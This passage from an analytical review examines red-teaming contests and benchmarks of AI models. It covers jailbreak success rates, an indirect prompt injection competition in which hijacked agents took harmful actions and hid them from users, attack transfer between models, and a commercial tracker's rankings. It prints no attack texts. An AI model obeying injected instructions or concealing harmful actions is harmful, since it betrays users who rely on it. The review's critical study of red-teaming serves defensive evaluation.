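Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, a fixed test for later models, from the successful attacks. They used a stricter automated judge to remove doubtful successes, then sampled up to five of the remaining attacks for each combination of behaviour and model. This gave them 4,700 attacks, out of a maximum of 4,840 for 44 behaviours and 22 models.

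The cap prevents the easiest models and behaviours from dominating the benchmark, as they would in a random sample of all successes. But the proportions in the benchmark don't measure how common each failure was, because a behaviour with thousands of successes against a model contributes five attacks, the same number as a behaviour with exactly five.

The researchers ran the benchmark on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, models violated their rules on between 20% and 60% of behaviours. With ten attacks, most models approached 100%. These rates are far above the competition's 3.4% because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked against some model. The increase from one attack to ten is also unsurprising, since ten independent attacks with a 40% chance of success each would produce at least one success 99% of the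 time.

The benchmark compares models more fairly than the competition does, because every model faces the same attacks. It slightly favours models that were not in the competition, because none of the attacks were developed against them. For a model that did take part, up to 220 of the 4,700 attacks had already succeeded against it.

Some results go beyond single examples. Zou and colleagues found one attack text that worked across many scenarios with only its goal changed. It succeeded on 58% of behaviours for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33% for Llama 3.3 70B. The scenarios form a defined set with written rules, and developers generally intend their models to follow such rules, so these results come close to demonstrating a systematic flaw. However, the researchers chose the text because it had spread so widely and tested it on scenarios from the same competition, so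 a clean retest would use new scenarios.

### The indirect prompt injection competition

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, Gray Swan corrected several weaknesses of earlier exercises. At DEF CON, safety layers had differed between vendors. The organisers of the Gray Swan contest asked vendors to switch off external filters, so the results describe the models themselves rather than products that run with filters on.

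Each participant saw the 13 models under a different set of random names, listed alphabetically with the first selected by default, so the default model was effectively random across participants. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, which implies that the average participant tried about four models. The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's number of attackers and its success rate.

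Deduplication used MD5, an exact hashing method, so it removed only identical texts aimed at the same model and scenario. The success rates of 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission therefore still include lightly edited copies and texts that participants reused against another model or scenario.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per chat, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, even though the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. With that much concentration, a correlation of only 0.01 between results from the same person would give a design effect of at least 43. The 95% margin of error for the overall 3.2% rate would then grow from 0.07 to about 0.43 percentage points. The paper's intervals for each type of agent, 0.1 to 0.2 points on either side, are therefore probably too narrow. The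 difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 1.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 1.3%, could be noise.

Conditions differed between models. Three could not process images, so they skipped the scenarios where an agent operates a computer through screenshots. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded especially often in those scenarios (16.2%), although Dziemian and colleagues say it would have ranked last even without them. The organisers also disabled extended reasoning for most models but left it on for three, including Gemini.

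The success criteria also affect the size of the gap. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final message. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of chats, and about 53% of those cases also met the concealment criteria. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were about 2% and 24%. Gemini's success rate is therefore 17 times Claude's under the contest's rules, but only about eight times if any harmful action counts. Users might prefer the simpler criterion, since an honest report doesn't undo the damage when an agent has emailed a confidential file to a stranger.

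#### What the transfer tests add

Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks on one model worked on others. They sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran them on all 13 models and two additional ones. Because this test reused old prompts, it measures how well existing attacks transfer, not how often new ones succeed.

The ranking changed somewhat. Qwen3 VL failed on 53% of the attacks and Nova 1 Premier on 51%, both worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed on 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 remained the strongest, failing on only 2.5%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, failed on 16% of these attacks, far fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

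The mix of attacks partly determines these percentages. The set included 344 attacks that had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 from Claude Opus 4.5, because so few attacks on it had succeeded. In the retest, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 67 attacks. At least half of the 44 worked on it again, so they made up about a third or more of its failures. A set with more attacks developed against strong models would have produced higher failure rates for every model.

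Many attacks failed when rerun, even on the model they had originally defeated. The contest had run each attack once, so some of its 8,648 successes were probably lucky. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs would give more stable results.

The 44 attacks that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

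Participants had defeated Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and a simpler possible explanation is that these were the easiest scenarios for every model. Attacks from those scenarios would then transfer well even if they exploited nothing fundamental. Comparing attacks from different models within these 13 scenarios would help separate the two explanations. It would also help to know how many people wrote the 44 attacks, since a few highly skilled participants may have produced most of them.

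The evidence for systematic failure is about as strong as in the 2025 competition. The template that one participant reused across 21 scenarios clearly exploited a weakness present in more than one situation. But the researchers found the template by searching through successful attacks, so the data don't show how often it would work in new scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the success rates as measures of real-world security, but they argue that even low rates are a meaningful risk for agents that process thousands of outside documents a day. That risk depends on how many of those documents contain attacks, which cannot be estimated from the contest. If 0.5% of attacks succeeded, an agent would be hijacked about once in every 20 million documents if one in 100,000 contained an attack, and about once in every 20,000 if one in 100 did.

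NIST, the UK AI Security Institute and several of the companies whose models took part helped analyse the data. Anthropic proposed the competition, and attacks succeeded least often against its models. Disguised model names and programmatic checks on the agents' actions make favouritism by participants or judges unlikely. The choice of scenarios and success criteria is harder for outsiders to assess, and only a small part of the data is public.

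### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from the company's contests and its own benchmarks. In early December 2026, its home page listed 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 had at least one success. They had sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 successes, a rate of 2.8% per message.

It is unclear which contests these totals cover. They can't cover all 19 contests the company has held since September 2024, because those involved 147 models and 8.5 million conversations, and the totals cover only 26 models. They appear directly below the newest contest, which ran from 16 to 27 November, but the ranking for that contest has only 24 models. Gray Swan may have left two models out of the ranking, or the totals may combine several recent contests. If all the messages came from the November contest, the average participant would have sent about 105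 a day for twelve days. A few heavy users or automated tools could explain that average, but the messages could also have been collected over a longer period.

According to the page, only 26% of participants ever succeeded, but those who did averaged 133 successes each, so the models look hard to break by the first figure and easy by the second. The low share of successful participants may reflect their inexperience more than the models' robustness. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes the October relaunch of the contest platform as a way to make red teaming accessible to people of all backgrounds, and newcomers would probably fail more often. The 2.8% can't be compared with the 3.2% from the indirect prompt injection competition, because one is a share of messages and the other a share of chats.

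In the November contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This 38-fold difference is strong evidence that GPT-6.1 Terra resisted this crowd better on these tasks, provided that the tasks and conditions were similar for both models. Differences between models ranked next to each other mean little without intervals that account for clustering. Rankings from different contests are even harder to compare because the participants, tasks and rules differ.

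The tracker's benchmarks are better suited to comparisons over time because they test each new release on the same tasks. Gray Swan draws the attacks for its tests from its public contests. On a test of safeguards against help with biological weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 2.9% of single attempts and Gemini 4 Neon on 6.2%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the items represent the intended harms or whether the judge is equally accurate on each model.

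Sharing contest data could give some developers an advantage. A company that trained on the attacks shared with it after the indirect prompt injection competition would probably do better on a later test with similar attacks, even if its models were no better at resisting new ones. Gray Swan could check for this by reporting results separately for attacks that no developer had seen.

The company also has a commercial interest in the results. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* markets the contests to leading developers as a way to test models before release, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers findings that customers can cite in their model cards. On 2 December, the company added benchmark results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently with Gray Swan's own protection. The unprotected model had just come last in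 the November contest. Gray Swan profits when developers worry about their rankings and when its protection looks effective. This does not show that the rankings are wrong, and the company publishes the data behind its charts and a policy on independence, but an independent replication would be valuable.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, offers a partial check on this kind of ranking. The researchers tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. Because this test measured cost rather than success per message, the two rankings could disagree and both be correct. Cost is more informative for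 a developer worried about a determined attacker, because a model that fails in 0.3% of messages may still be cheap to break if the attacker can automate thousands of attempts.
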